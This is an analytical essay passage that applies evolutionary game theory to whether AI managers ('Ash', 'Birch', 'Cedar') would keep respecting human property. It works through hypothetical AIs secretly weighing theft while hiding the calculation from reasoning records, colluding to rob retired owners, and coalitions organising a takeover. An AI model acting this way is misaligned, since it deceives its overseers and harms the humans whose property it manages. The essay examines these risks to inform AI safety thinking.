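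Cedar's advantage disappears if honesty towards partners can't be separated from honesty towards owners. Perhaps an AI that learns to respect contracts and titles can't easily learn to ignore the titles of idle owners, just as a person who blushes at one lie tends to blush at others. In that case partners would select for honesty towards themselves, and owners would benefit by accident. Models of selection can't settle whether this is so, because it depends on how minds work. But developers can train AIs on very specific situations, so it would be risky to assume that nobody could separate the two kinds of honesty.

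### Why clever agents need not be generous

Some people hope that very capable AIs would cooperate with humans because of the way they make decisions. The idea comes from Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers an agent two boxes, one of which contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that considers only what its choice can cause takes both boxes, since the money is already in place. An agent that follows *logical decision theory* takes only the second box, because it accounts for the fact that the predictor has worked out how it reasons, and it usually gets the million. Taking only the second box earns more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

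Two agents of this sort can also cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if each can tell how the other reasons. Each cooperates only if the other's behaviour depends on its own, and would cheat a partner that cooperated no matter what, so their cooperation does not show that they are friendly. Similarly, such an agent gives up the $1,000 only when doing so affects whether it gets the million, and would take both boxes if somebody filled the second one regardless of what it would do.

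Retired owners are in much the same position as that last partner. Their land will be there whether or not the AI is disposed to leave it alone. Logical decision theory therefore gives an AI that doesn't care about humans no extra reason to spare them, and it might help the AI conspire with other AIs.

Before they hand over control, humans can bargain with an AI by refusing to deploy it if it would later rob them. This can influence the AI only if their decision depends on what that particular AI would do. If they release any AI that seems 60% likely to keep its word, they will release a convincing traitor as readily as an honest AI, so the traitor loses nothing by betraying them. To do better, they would need to understand the AI's mind well enough to predict its choices long after it had become far more capable than they are. People who understood that much could probably build an AI that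 respected their property without any bargain.

An AI could still have reason not to rob the defenceless if most of the other agents it expected to deal with, weighted by how much they had to offer, would shun it for the robbery. This leaves open why those agents would shun it.

Koons examines a similar problem, in which some agents refuse to deal with anyone who demands an unfairly large share. Refusing benefits everybody by discouraging unfairness, but each agent would rather leave it to others. In one of Koons's examples, two agents get 2 each if both refuse and 1 each if neither does. If only one refuses, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by dealing with unfair agents, whatever the other does, so fairness breaks down.

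Koons proposes shunning the free riders as well. Agents deal only on fair terms, and only with others that follow the same rule. In a revised version of the example, two agents get 3 each if both follow this rule and 2 each if neither does. If only one follows it, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 1. Neither gains by abandoning the rule if the other keeps it, but neither gains by adopting it alone, so an unfair society can also last.

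AIs could extend such a rule to humans by shunning any AI that robbed a human and any AI that did business with the robber. But Koons also notes that there are infinitely many such rules, one for each idea of fairness. A rule that left humans out could be just as stable, which is the same problem Sugden found with protecting the helpless.

The one source of influence owners have of their own is their choice of manager. Someone who owns a block of flats but does no work still decides who gets the management fee, which is worth having. As long as courts enforce human titles and owners, or somebody they trust, can tell which AI is which, owners can hire Birch and turn away Ash and Cedar. Human owners could therefore exert considerable selection in favour of AIs that are honest with idle owners. But this choice influences only AIs that want the contract, and fewer of them would need it as the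 human share of wealth shrank.

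## Selection when misconduct goes unseen

Owners can hire Birch and turn away Ash only if somebody can tell the two apart. Suppose nobody can, and many thefts also go unnoticed. Dekel and colleagues' result then implies that only mutual cheating can be stable in Gauthier's game. Birch seems bound to lose ground, because Ash earns whatever Birch earns and also keeps the stolen money.

Yet many people follow rules when they are alone, and evolutionary theorists have tried to explain why. Groups with obedient members might outcompete other groups. A few obedient agents might change how everybody else behaves. Or obedience might spare an agent from having to work out when theft would benefit it.

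### Punishment and competition between groups

In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated agents that initially place no value on norms. The agents live in groups and repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a joint project and whether to punish members who don't. In "us versus nature" projects, such as driving off predators, a group's success depends on its own effort. In "us versus them" projects, such as fights over territory, it depends on making more effort than rival groups.

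Each agent picks the action that gives it the most utility. Leaving out punishment, Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, write this as

u = (1 − η)π + ηvx

Here π is the agent's expected material payoff, x is 1 if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the value the norm places on contributing. The weight η runs from 0, for an agent that cares only about its payoff, to 1, for an agent that cares only about the norm. The norm stays fixed, but η evolves because offspring inherit it with occasional random changes.

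If contributing leaves an agent worse off by k, it contributes only when

η > k/(k + v)

With v at 1, an agent accepts a loss of 0.5 only if η is above one third, and a loss of 10 only if η is above 91%. So η measures the strength of terminal lawfulness, much like the sum of money at which Birch would give in.

Selection acts on η both within and between groups. Within a group, agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which always favours a lower η. But groups whose members contribute more are more likely to leave descendant groups, which can favour a higher η.

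Punishment reduces the conflict between the two levels. Suppose contributing leaves an agent worse off by 1, and each punisher takes 0.3 from every member who doesn't contribute. With four punishers in the group, a free rider loses 1.2, so even an agent with no regard for the norm contributes. Members who value the norm then do no worse by contributing than by free riding, although those who punish still lose something by punishing. Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishment than when they promoted only contributing. Intermediate weights on the norm were usually the most common, but a few "oversocialized" agents would make any sacrifice, however extreme, and a few "undersocialized" ones ignored norms completely.

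In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa (2024) reran essentially the same model with 121 combinations of values for contributing and punishing. Where internalisation evolved, the average weight settled between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80% of agents contributed. But cooperation tended to fail when the value for contributing was very high, and at one such setting only about 3% contributed. A likely reason is that when that value is very high, even agents with a small weight make sacrifices, so selection within groups removes them.

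A weight of 0.3 would not protect owners from an agent facing a large temptation. With v at 1, such an agent passes up gains only up to about 0.43. It might never pocket a month's rent but still join a seizure worth a hundred times as much.

Inequality among the agents can also prevent internalisation. Lozano and colleagues let members fight over their shares after each project, with the higher-ranked member winning 90% of the time and taking everything the other had just received. When differences in rank could grow without limit, early winners kept winning. The lower half of each group contributed and the upper half lived off them. Hardly any internalisation evolved, because the agents who might have gained from it had few offspring. Substantial internalisation appeared only when the researchers capped the differences in rank. A population of AIs in which each generation is far more capable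 than the last seems closer to the version without a cap.

Among AI workers, a firm is probably the closest equivalent to a group. In these simulations, half of each new generation moves to another group, which keeps groups mixed. A firm could instead staff itself entirely with copies of one mind. Since the copies would all be equally honest, none could outbreed a more honest colleague, and only competition between firms would remain. This could produce much stronger internalisation in AIs than in people. But if managers copy whichever worker reports the best results, a worker that takes credit or money from its colleagues again has an advantage.

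Firms could also instil a rule deliberately. Dutta, Levine and Modica, in *The Whip and the Bible*, treat internalisation as something a group can invest in, as an alternative to incentives. This would be unusually cheap per worker for AIs, because one trained mind can be copied. If auditing a worker costs $1 a day and training an honest mind costs $10 million, a firm with a million copies saves enough on audits to cover the training in ten days.

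A firm has reason to pay for honesty towards itself, but competition between firms rewards whatever makes them grow. Suppose two firms run by AIs each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half its profits to human shareholders and grows by 5% a year. The other cancels its shareholders' claims, keeps all its profits and grows by 10%. It could do this even if all its workers were scrupulous towards their colleagues. After 50 years the second firm is about ten times as large as the first, unless courts stop it or lenders refuse to deal with it.

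Punishment might not correct this, because groups can also punish people for breaking harmful norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives norms of sexual purity as an example. Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations give good reason to think that competing groups can come to value a rule for its own sake. But the researchers supply the norm in the model, so the simulations give no reason to expect that a rule valued by AIs would cover retired humans.

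### A minority that obeys unseen

Gavrilets and Richerson's punishers can also find every free rider, whereas an owner who never checks the accounts finds none. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, ask what happens when about half of all actions escape observation. Each agent can pay a cost c to produce a larger benefit for its group. Before deciding, it learns the probability p that the others will see what it does, which varies at random between 0 and 1. The group withholds that round's benefits from anyone it sees failing to contribute. Apart from occasional errors, an agent contributes when

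p · B ≥ (1 − w)c

B is the average share of the benefits in the previous round, and w is the agent's propensity to contribute. An agent with a w of 0 contributes only when it expects to lose more by free riding, while an agent with a w of 1 contributes even if it is sure nobody is watching.

The internalisers in this model are conformists. Their w moves towards 1 while most of their group contributes, and towards 0 otherwise. Other agents either keep the same w for life or change it in whichever direction increases their payoff. Internalisers start as 2% of the population and can die out. For comparison, Odouard and colleagues ran the same simulations with unconditional contributors instead of internalisers.

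Internalisers never became a majority. Their average share ranged from about a third to almost nothing. They made the most difference when it was around 10%, which happened when benefits were high enough to make cooperation possible but too low to make it easy. In most such conditions, having internalisers at least doubled the amount of cooperation above what random errors produced, and most of the increase came from other agents.

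The other agents cooperated more because they had more to lose. If c is 1 and B is 1.25, a calculator contributes only when the chance of detection is at least 80%. If more contributions raise B to 2.5, the threshold falls to 40%. Internalisers helped to keep B high. In one version of the model, cooperative groups stayed cooperative 96% of the time if more than a fifth of their members were internalisers, and 76% of the time if fewer were. In the other version, internalisers also helped to end slumps. Slumps of more than 3,000 rounds made up a third of the total time spent in slumps when internalisers were absent, and 3% when they were present.

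However, internalisers became less common after they succeeded. When cooperation was high, they contributed even in secret, while calculators gained an advantage by not contributing whenever detection was unlikely. Internalisers were not at this disadvantage when cooperation was low, because they had stopped contributing too.

If something similar happened among AIs, one Birch for every nine Ashes might make the Ashes considerably more honest. This is encouraging because Birch doesn't have to win the competition. But the effect depends on groups competing, and on Ash having some chance of being caught and something to lose if it is. When p is zero, a calculator won't contribute, however large B is. The Ashes might behave better towards other AIs, which notice some thefts and can exclude the thief, but continue skimming from owners who notice none.

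Conformity is also a weak form of protection. A conformist Birch would pass up a safe theft as long as most other AIs did the same, but would no longer hold back if most of them began robbing humans. The review *Modelling social norms* describes a model by Gavrilets that gives separate weights to a person's own standard, the disapproval of peers, the wish to do as peers do, and compliance with an authority. An AI that put most weight on its own standard or on the law's authority could keep paying rents after other AIs had stopped.

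Kido and Takezawa found that conformity stayed rare in their simulations if agents began with almost none. But conformity could support cooperation when they assumed it had already evolved for another purpose, such as learning useful behaviour from others. AIs may start from a similar position, because many learn to imitate human writing before anyone trains them for a job, and they could pick up people's attitudes to property from it. However, the outcome in a conformist population depends heavily on its starting point. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) shows that when actions, stated beliefs and preferences about norms all evolve together, even the prisoner's dilemma has many stable outcomes.

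### The cost of checking whether theft pays

So far, Ash has known for free when a theft is safe. Suppose instead that an employee often has chances to steal, and must spend effort worth 1 to check each one. One chance in 200 really is safe. One check in 1,000 goes wrong, so that the employee steals in front of a witness and loses a job worth 1,000, which adds an average of 1 to the cost of each check. Checking is worthwhile only if the prize G satisfies

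G/200 > 1 + 1

or G > 400. For smaller prizes, an employee who never thinks about stealing does better than one who always checks.

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton study how such costs affect preferences. One of their games is Alger's example of two people fishing in the same lake. If agents always optimise and know each other's preferences, the stable preference in that game is mildly spiteful, and each person subtracts a fifth of the other's payoff from their own when deciding what to do. If each person's effort helped the other by as much as it now harms them, the stable preference would be to add a third of the other's payoff instead.

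They then add agents that always take the same action, such as fishing with an effort of 4, instead of optimising. If working out the best response lowers an agent's payoff even slightly compared with acting by rote, neither kindness nor spite survives in a single game. The only stable strategy is to always take the action that two selfish agents would have settled on.

This result can reverse when agents play several games. An agent that acts by rote needs a separate habit for each game and incurs a penalty for each one. An agent with a general preference incurs one penalty for the preference and one for the ability to optimise. In simulations with two games, agents with general preferences took over when the penalty for each habit was about 1% of what a player earned from a game, or somewhat less. That is at least 100 times the penalty DiGiovanni and colleagues set for optimising, and they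 accept that the ratio might look unrealistic. They argue that an agent develops the ability to optimise once, whereas it has to learn each new habit and recognise when to use it.

Property law covers flats, shares, patents and bank accounts, so a general disposition to respect titles could likewise take less effort than a separate policy for each. Cedar, the manager that is honest with its partners and robs everyone else, has to keep track of who counts as a partner, and that effort might outweigh the small amount it steals. But a rule with the single exception "unless the owner is human" is hardly more complicated than a rule with no exceptions.

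The model gives reason to expect general preferences, but they need not be good. When one player's effort harmed the other in nine games out of ten, the population became spiteful and earned close to the lowest total payoffs. The model also assumes that agents know one another's preferences, so it can't by itself explain why an agent would be honest when its motives are hidden. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the model might apply to AIs trained together, because developers often penalise complexity in training and neural networks may be biased towards simple functions.

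The argument would be weaker for AIs that could calculate with little effort and few mistakes. If each check reduces an AI's payoff by 0.001, and it makes the employee's mistake only once in 100,000 checks, the total expected loss per check falls from 2 to 0.011. Checking is then worthwhile for any prize above 2.2, which leaves few thefts that an AI would do better not to think about. Lozano and colleagues' model includes a cost of calculating and a cost of internalising the norm, but they set the two equal, so every agent bears the same cost whatever weight it gives the norm. If only internalisation had a cost, agents that valued the norm would begin at a disadvantage.

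Accurate calculation may stay difficult, though. An AI considering a theft has to predict what other AIs will notice and how they will respond, and those AIs will be getting smarter too. Mistakes could remain common even if each calculation were instant.

### Cooperating without looking

An agent may have a reason not to calculate even when calculation takes no effort and is accurate. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) describes a game in which the first player receives a sealed envelope containing the gain from betraying the second player in that round. The first player can open the envelope before deciding whether to cooperate, or cooperate without looking. The second player sees whether the first player opened the envelope and what the first player did, and then either keeps playing or leaves for good.

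Suppose cooperation brings the first player 1 a round and there is a 90% chance of another round, so a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Nine envelopes in ten offer 2 for a betrayal and the tenth offers 30. Someone who always looks will cooperate when the envelope says 2 and betray when it says 30. If the second player gains 1 from cooperation and loses 20 from a betrayal, dealing with such a person brings

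0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

a round on average. The second player therefore does better to leave anyone who looks. Knowing this, a first player who looks may as well betray at once, and can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8. Never looking brings 10.

The second player only has to notice whether the first player looks, and people often can, because someone who is tempted tends to hesitate or ask questions. Players don't have to choose this strategy deliberately. According to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the game, people follow it because of their feelings and principles, such as being unable to fathom trading lives for money, and the more successful principles spread through imitation and learning. Of all these models, this one comes closest to explaining an internalised rule, because the agent benefits specifically from not recalculating whether obedience is in its interest.

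But an AI could look without anyone noticing. It might weigh up a theft in a few milliseconds and then behave as though it had never considered it. In the example, a player who looked in secret, and betrayed only when the number in the envelope was 30, could expect about 20.5 instead of 10. Owners who suspected this would stop trusting anyone. Records of an AI's reasoning might make looking easier to detect than it is in people, provided the AI couldn't do the same calculation outside those records.

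A large enough prize would also end the arrangement. If the tenth envelope held 100 instead of 30, immediate betrayal would yield 11.8 on average, more than the relationship is worth. Not looking is worthwhile only while the average temptation is smaller than the value of keeping the partner. Human holdings would be an exceptionally large temptation, and a retired owner can offer an AI little more than a management fee to stay honest.

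### Whether the rule survives a larger prize

Suppose that AIs have learned to leave property alone without checking whether seizing it would be profitable, and that seizure then becomes profitable. An AI that skips the check only to save effort still has reason to make it when the property is valuable enough, like the employee with the threshold of 400. Its restraint would therefore fail in the case that matters most to human owners. Such an AI is instrumentally lawful, even if it has not thought about theft for years. An AI that values the rule itself does not have this reason to check, however valuable the property is.

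When prizes are small, both kinds of AI leave them alone and avoid the effort of checking, so selection does little to favor one over the other. Which kind becomes common could then depend on chance differences in how the AIs learn, or on whether a developer deliberately trains them with large prizes.

How quickly an agent can change also matters. People can't discard guilt as soon as it stops being useful, so a rule can outlast the conditions that produced it by many generations. A developer could retrain an AI in weeks, and an AI that can edit itself might need only an afternoon to drop a rule it follows merely as a shortcut.

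*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence that slower selection helps unselfish agents. In its model, players meet repeatedly and adjust their strategies. When both players accepted only changes that raised their own payoffs, about 6% of pairs in one version of the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual cooperation. When one player tried to raise the pair's total payoff, and to even out their payoffs whenever they differed, most pairs ended up cooperating. Selection favoured selfish learning if learning rules changed about as fast as strategies, but other rules could displace it if learning rules changed more slowly.

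By this reasoning, a developer that selects AIs on weekly profits should expect more selfish ones than a developer that waits several years to see how their dealings turn out. But the unselfish player in these simulations prospers because its partner learns to cooperate in return. A retired owner who never looks at the accounts can't learn to reward an honest AI manager, however long the developer waits.

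## Lawful agents before and after seizure becomes easy

Suppose that nine in ten of an economy's AIs are copies of Birch, which values obeying the law, and the rest are copies of Ash, which obeys only while this serves its other goals. For now, audits catch small thefts and the police could easily stop a large one, so the copies of Ash leave human property alone. Owners, lenders and trainers see no difference in how the two kinds work, so they have no reason to copy one more than the other.

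### A thousand generations without a theft

Even a small cost of being Birch can then matter a great deal. Birch might spend a little computing time checking whether a payment is lawful, when Ash checks only whether anyone would object. Suppose this makes Birch's copies multiply 0.1% more slowly than Ash's in each generation, meaning each round of copying. The ratio of Birches to Ashes after 1,000 generations is its starting value multiplied by

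0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 1,000 generations, the number of Birches for every Ash falls from 9 to 3.3, and the Birches' share of the population falls from 90% to 77%. After 5,000 generations, their share is about 6%. A thousand generations would take people about 25,000 years, but would take 19 years at a firm that makes new copies of its workers every week.

The same arithmetic can favour Birch. If Birch saves effort by not calculating whether theft is worthwhile, and multiplies 0.1% faster as a result, the ratio of Birch to the other kind grows 2.7-fold over 1,000 generations. If the two kinds multiply at exactly the same rate, then in the standard model of a population of fixed size, one kind eventually takes over by chance. The probability that it is Birch equals Birch's starting share, here 90%.

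Until somebody can rob humans safely, the mix of Ashes and Birches depends on luck and small differences in running costs, neither of which is related to how safe humans are.

### One windfall

Now suppose that seizure becomes easy. To illustrate, say AIs own capital worth 100, of which the Ashes hold 10 and the Birches 90, and humans own another 20. If the Ashes take all 20 and nobody stops them, they hold 30 of the 120 that AIs now own, so their share of AI capital rises from 10% to 25%.

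The Birches owned 90 of the economy's 120 before the theft and still own 90 after it. Terminally lawful agents still hold three quarters of AI capital, but humans have nothing. Terminal lawfulness can therefore survive a seizure without protecting anyone.

After the theft, the Ashes' share of capital depends on growth rates. If stolen land earns the same return as any other land, and both kinds of AI reinvest what they earn, that share stays at 25%. The theft tripled the ratio of the Ashes' capital to the Birches', from 1/9 to 1/3, but only once. If the Ashes also grew 0.1% faster per generation, the ratio would triple in about 1,100 generations, triple again over the next 1,100, and keep rising until hardly any Birches were left. A single chance to rob humans is therefore less of a threat to terminal lawfulness than a tiny but permanent growth disadvantage.

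The windfall could turn into a lasting advantage if, for example, the Ashes used it to rob the Birches next. It could also fade if the Birches refused to lend to the Ashes. If this slowed the Ashes' growth by 0.1% per generation, the ratio would return to 1/9 after about 1,100 generations. Even then, the humans wouldn't benefit unless someone made the Ashes give the property back.

Theft is most tempting, relative to what the thieves already own, when there are few of them. Taking 20 would have made the Ashes 21 times as rich if they had held only 1 of the 100, but only 22% richer if they had held 90. However, a small group of thieves also faces many agents who might stop them.

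### How much enforcement is enough

Terminal lawfulness concerns an agent's own conduct, so a Birch that would not steal may or may not stop others from stealing. Some Birches, which we can call enforcers, might spend their own money to defend a stranger's title. Others, which we can call abstainers, might obey the law themselves but not intervene when others break it.

Suppose the thieves fight the enforcers, the abstainers stay out of it, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the capital it commits. If the thieves lose, they forfeit everything they own. Let e be the enforcers' capital, t the thieves' capital, H the human holdings, and k the effectiveness of a unit of the thieves' capital compared with a unit of the enforcers'. The thieves win with probability kt/(e + kt), so seizure is profitable on average when

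kt · H > e · t

or simply when e < kH. The thieves' own capital cancels out, because a larger band is more likely to win but has more to lose. When the two sides are equally effective, enforcers need to own as much as the humans they protect. With human holdings of 20 and thieves who own 10, the thieves can expect the following:

| Enforcers' capital (out of the Birches' 90) | Thieves' average gain if k = 1 | Thieves' average gain if k = 5 |
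|---|---|---|
| 90 | −7.0 | +0.7 |
| 45 | −4.5 | +5.8 |
| 20 | 0 | +11.4 |
| 10 | +5.0 | +15.0 |

In the bottom row, 90% of AI capital belongs to agents that would never steal, but robbing humans is still profitable because most of those agents are abstainers. The right-hand column shows how seizure could become easy. If new weapons or hacking tools make attackers five times as effective as defenders (k = 5), even 90 units of enforcement aren't quite enough to make robbery unprofitable. Less enforcement is needed if human holdings shrink relative to AI capital. If humans own 1 unit instead of 20, five units of enforcement are enough even when k is 5.

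This crude model leaves out trade with humans and the precedent effect, both of which would make seizure less attractive. But a similar threshold appears in a more careful model of a different problem. *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) models villagers who share a fishery or a forest. Some take as much as they can, some restrain themselves, and some restrain themselves and also give up part of their earnings to punish the first group. Nobody punishes those who fail to punish. Each type becomes more common when it earns more than the average.

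Restraint can last in this model if the damage from punishment is large enough compared with the gain from greed. But universal greed can always last too, since a lone enforcer would lose too much by punishing everybody. A long-standing norm can collapse when a higher fish price or a better net makes greed more profitable, or when outsiders arrive whom the villagers can't punish. Sethi and Somanathan also find that a temporary shock can permanently damage the stock of fish. They give no numerical values for their parameters, but a reconstruction in the SES Library, an online collection of such models, includes one regime in which all the restrained villagers end up greedy.

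If this carries over, a short period in which AIs can safely rob humans could be as bad as a long one. Better defences might arrive a year later, but by then there could be too few enforcers left to use them, and humans could have no property left to defend.

The fishery research also describes how groups of lobster fishermen in Maine claim territories, warn intruders, and destroy the equipment of those who come back. The destruction is illegal, so a fisherman usually does it alone and in secret. Birch wouldn't do it, because an agent that values obeying the law won't break it to punish intruders. A population of Birches therefore needs courts and police that authorise some of them to act. Thieves who first captured or disabled those institutions might leave many willing enforcers waiting for a lawful order.

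Enforcers can also disappear while everything seems to be going well. Suppose enforcers and abstainers among the Birches each start with 45 units of capital, and k is 1. Staying ready to fight slows the enforcers' growth by 0.1% per generation compared with everyone else. No one steals, because theft would be unprofitable. After about 1,200 generations, the enforcers' share of AI capital has fallen to 20%, and if human holdings have kept pace with AI capital, theft becomes profitable. Until then, observers would have seen a law-abiding society in which a declining number of agents seemed to be wasting money on preparing to fight. A tax that made abstainers and Ashes pay their part of the cost would solve this problem, as long as someone still saw the need for it.

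Law can hold even if some of its enforcers obey it only instrumentally. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. A self-interested member keeps this commitment because the others would punish a deserter. Members could rob a minority without being punished only if a majority of the group, weighted by power, deserted at the same moment. Recruiting that majority is dangerous because anyone approached has reason to report the plot and might be punished for keeping quiet.

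A few Birches would make recruitment much more dangerous for conspirators. If one agent in ten would always report a plot, a conspirator who approached 20 agents at random would have a 12% chance of going unreported, and one who approached 50 would have about a 0.5% chance. An agent that abstains from the plot therefore helps even if all it does is call the police. This protection depends on conspirators not knowing whom to trust. If AIs could identify fellow Ashes with 99.9% accuracy, a conspirator could approach 50 of them with a 95% chance of meeting no informer.

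A takeover might also require persuading fewer minds than there are AIs. The LessWrong post notes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. Hanson expects most workers to be copies of a few hundred originals, and in such an economy the leading families of copies might be in nearly the same position as those three agents.

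Human evidence on how well law protects people without others' goodwill is hard to find. Nobody robs left-handed people as a group, but most people wouldn't want to even if it were legal. *Might law save us* suggests looking at criminals and hated minorities, whom others would often be glad to rob. The post gives a tentative view, not based on extensive research, that law usually protects even them to some degree.

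### Will lawful agents be outcompeted?

So far, the two dispositions have stayed fixed and only the number of agents with each has changed. Two further worries over longer periods are that competition may keep removing agents whose values put them at a disadvantage, and that the values themselves may *drift*, meaning that copies gradually come to want different things from the originals.

In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson himself warns that where enforcement is weak, competition among ems will select for cheating that looks like success as well as for honest success. He concludes that this gives ems more reason to choose legal institutions under which cheats don't prosper. Ems would have better enforcement tools than we do. A court could consult an archived copy of a suspect, saved just before the crime, to find out what the suspect knew and intended. The police could send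 a short-lived copy to search private records in isolation, report only whether it had found a crime, and then end.

These tools might well be enough to catch Ash. But ems would have a strong interest in using them against cheats who harm other ems, and less interest in using them to look for thefts from retired humans. Hanson also suspects that families of copies would be better at forming coalitions than human families are, so em courts would have to work harder to stay out of politics.

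Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues more generally that competition could drive out humour, love, play and perhaps consciousness. An upload that spends its evenings on poetry will earn less than one that works all night. If uploads can copy themselves freely, the ones that work all night will multiply until the poets are a negligible fraction of the population. Any trait that puts its owner at a net competitive disadvantage is at risk in the same way, including terminal lawfulness if it slows copying by even 0.1%.

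Bostrom distinguishes agents that lose what they have from agents that own a shrinking share of a growing total. The poets might be able to live with a shrinking share, although Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of the resources others would use up. A shrinking share is more dangerous for lawful agents because their deterrent depends on how much they own compared with what a thief could take. If their share falls far enough, humans may lose their property outright.

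Bostrom's remedy is to change agents' incentives, for instance by taxing one kind of agent and subsidising another. In the long run this would require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, because a country that held back its most productive agents would fall behind countries that didn't. This argument is more persuasive for poetry than for property law. Countries with secure property tend to grow faster, so one that pays for enforcement may gain on its rivals. Protecting owners who produce nothing is a more doubtful case, because it makes a country richer only if robbing them would frighten everybody else. If it wouldn't, Bostrom's argument applies in full.

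The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* examines the *strategy-stealing assumption*, from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that good values are no handicap because a good agent can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources. A utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips would then save, invest and fight in the same way, and would differ only in how they eventually used what they gained. Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. Rivals may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, good agents may have frail humans to protect, and an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can keep the resources that others use to stop their successors' values from drifting.

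The assumption is almost exactly true for Ash and Birch until seizure becomes possible, because before then every profitable strategy is legal and Birch can copy it. Afterwards, seizure is the one profitable strategy that Birch can't copy without giving up its commitment to obeying property law.

Carlsmith worries most about "locusts", agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake and can't be bargained with. Ash isn't a locust. If seizing the 20 units of human holdings would use up 5 in fighting, the Ashes would gain only 15, so they would do better to accept 16 and leave humans the other 4. But this is extortion, and nothing would prevent the Ashes from coming back for the rest.

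Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of constraint on competition, and takes seriously the risk that the constraint becomes tyranny or stagnation. A reader commented that much less might be needed, putting the chance that defence would be easier than attack in a conflict over space at perhaps 80%. The reader is in effect betting that k stays low. Carlsmith had already expressed surprise in the talk at how confident people are about this, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify such confidence about weapons nobody has built.

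### Values that change with use

Assadi thinks the first AIs will be quite easy to align, but still expects their values to drift. Assadi told Filan that neither an AI nor a human brain keeps its values in a separate file that stays the same while everything else changes. Learning a new trade may therefore change what an AI or a person wants.

Drift could weaken terminal lawfulness even if it put agents at no disadvantage. Suppose one Birch in 10,000 turns into an Ash in each generation, and no Ash ever turns into a Birch. After 10,000 generations, the Birches' share of the population would fall to about 37% of its original level. If Ashes turned into Birches at the same rate, the population would settle at half Birches and half Ashes. Bostrom makes the same point about valued traits in general, that losses have to be balanced by an equal flow in the other direction. It isn't obvious what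 would turn an Ash into a Birch, apart from deliberate retraining.

Assadi wants incentives to take over as values fade, and their big advantage is that they work with almost any goals. An AI that wants only paperclips can take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and Assadi thinks it would often prefer this to a risky revolution.

This plan would rely on incentives most when there is least reason to trust them. According to the seizure inequality, incentives are strongest early on, when AIs' values are also closest to what their makers intended. Once those values have drifted, Assadi would be relying mostly on the precedent effect, which itself partly depends on AIs believing that some other AIs are terminally lawful. Incentives may still be the better choice if drift turns out to be fast.

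### Copying a mind exactly

Software can guard against copying mistakes in ways that living things never could. Bostrom points out that error-correcting codes can make such mistakes negligible, and that an upload can check that a copy is identical to the original before running it. The copy would then change only through later events, such as learning or enhancement.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes a way to stop that as well. Testers put copies of an emulation through staged situations and examine its software until they clearly understand its loyalties. They then save the emulation's state, and each copy made from it works for a short time before a fresh one replaces it.

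Suppose a year of work gives Birch a one in 1,000 chance of losing its respect for law. If each copy inherits the mind and memories of the one before it, the line has only a 37% chance of still being lawful after 1,000 years. If the firm instead restores every worker from the saved file each Monday, a copy has at most a one in 50,000 chance of changing during the week. A copy that does change has no successors, so drift does not accumulate, and the risk is no higher in the thousandth year than in the first.

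This requires workers that accept deletion. Shulman uses the term *superorganism* for a group of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups because they could do each short task with a fresh copy of a worker saved at its most productive moment.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that it is far from obvious that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind, contrary to the intuition he attributes to Shulman that they fit in a small file. Workers assigned to different tasks adapt to them, and their values may change along with their skills. Finding and removing the differences could be expensive, and there is no easy way to merge what thousands of specialists have learned back into one mind. A firm that instead used copies of a single generalist for everything would have workers who are worse at each job than the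 best specialist.

If a worker that keeps its memories becomes 2% more productive every year, then after 20 years a worker restored from the original file produces a third less than one that kept its memories. The firm could save a new file every year, but each new file would include any drift that the tests missed. Developers of present-day AI face a version of this problem. They can run any number of identical copies of a model, but they keep replacing it with newly trained ones, whose values they have to check again.

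Bostrom suggests ways to limit drift while still learning. An upload could appoint an earlier copy of itself as overseer, with the power to reverse any change that the original would have rejected. Bostrom also imagines a singleton that sends colonists beyond its reach and gives each one a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, one of which requires them to pass the same desire on to their offspring. These colonists would be designed to value obedience to the law as an end in itself. Checks on offspring would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

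Even slow improvement in these checks would greatly reduce the chance that anybody ever defects. With a constant 1% chance of defection per generation, somebody almost certainly defects within 500 generations. If the chance is 1% in the first generation, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third and so on, the chance of any defection over a million generations is only about 13%. The hard part is making a check that a much cleverer mind can't fool.

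But exact copying doesn't stop selection. It preserves Ash's file as well as Birch's, so if Ashes multiply 0.1% faster, they keep that advantage, just as Birches keep their honesty. Bostrom therefore treats preventing unwanted variants as only a supplement to other measures, since the original population will already contain some.

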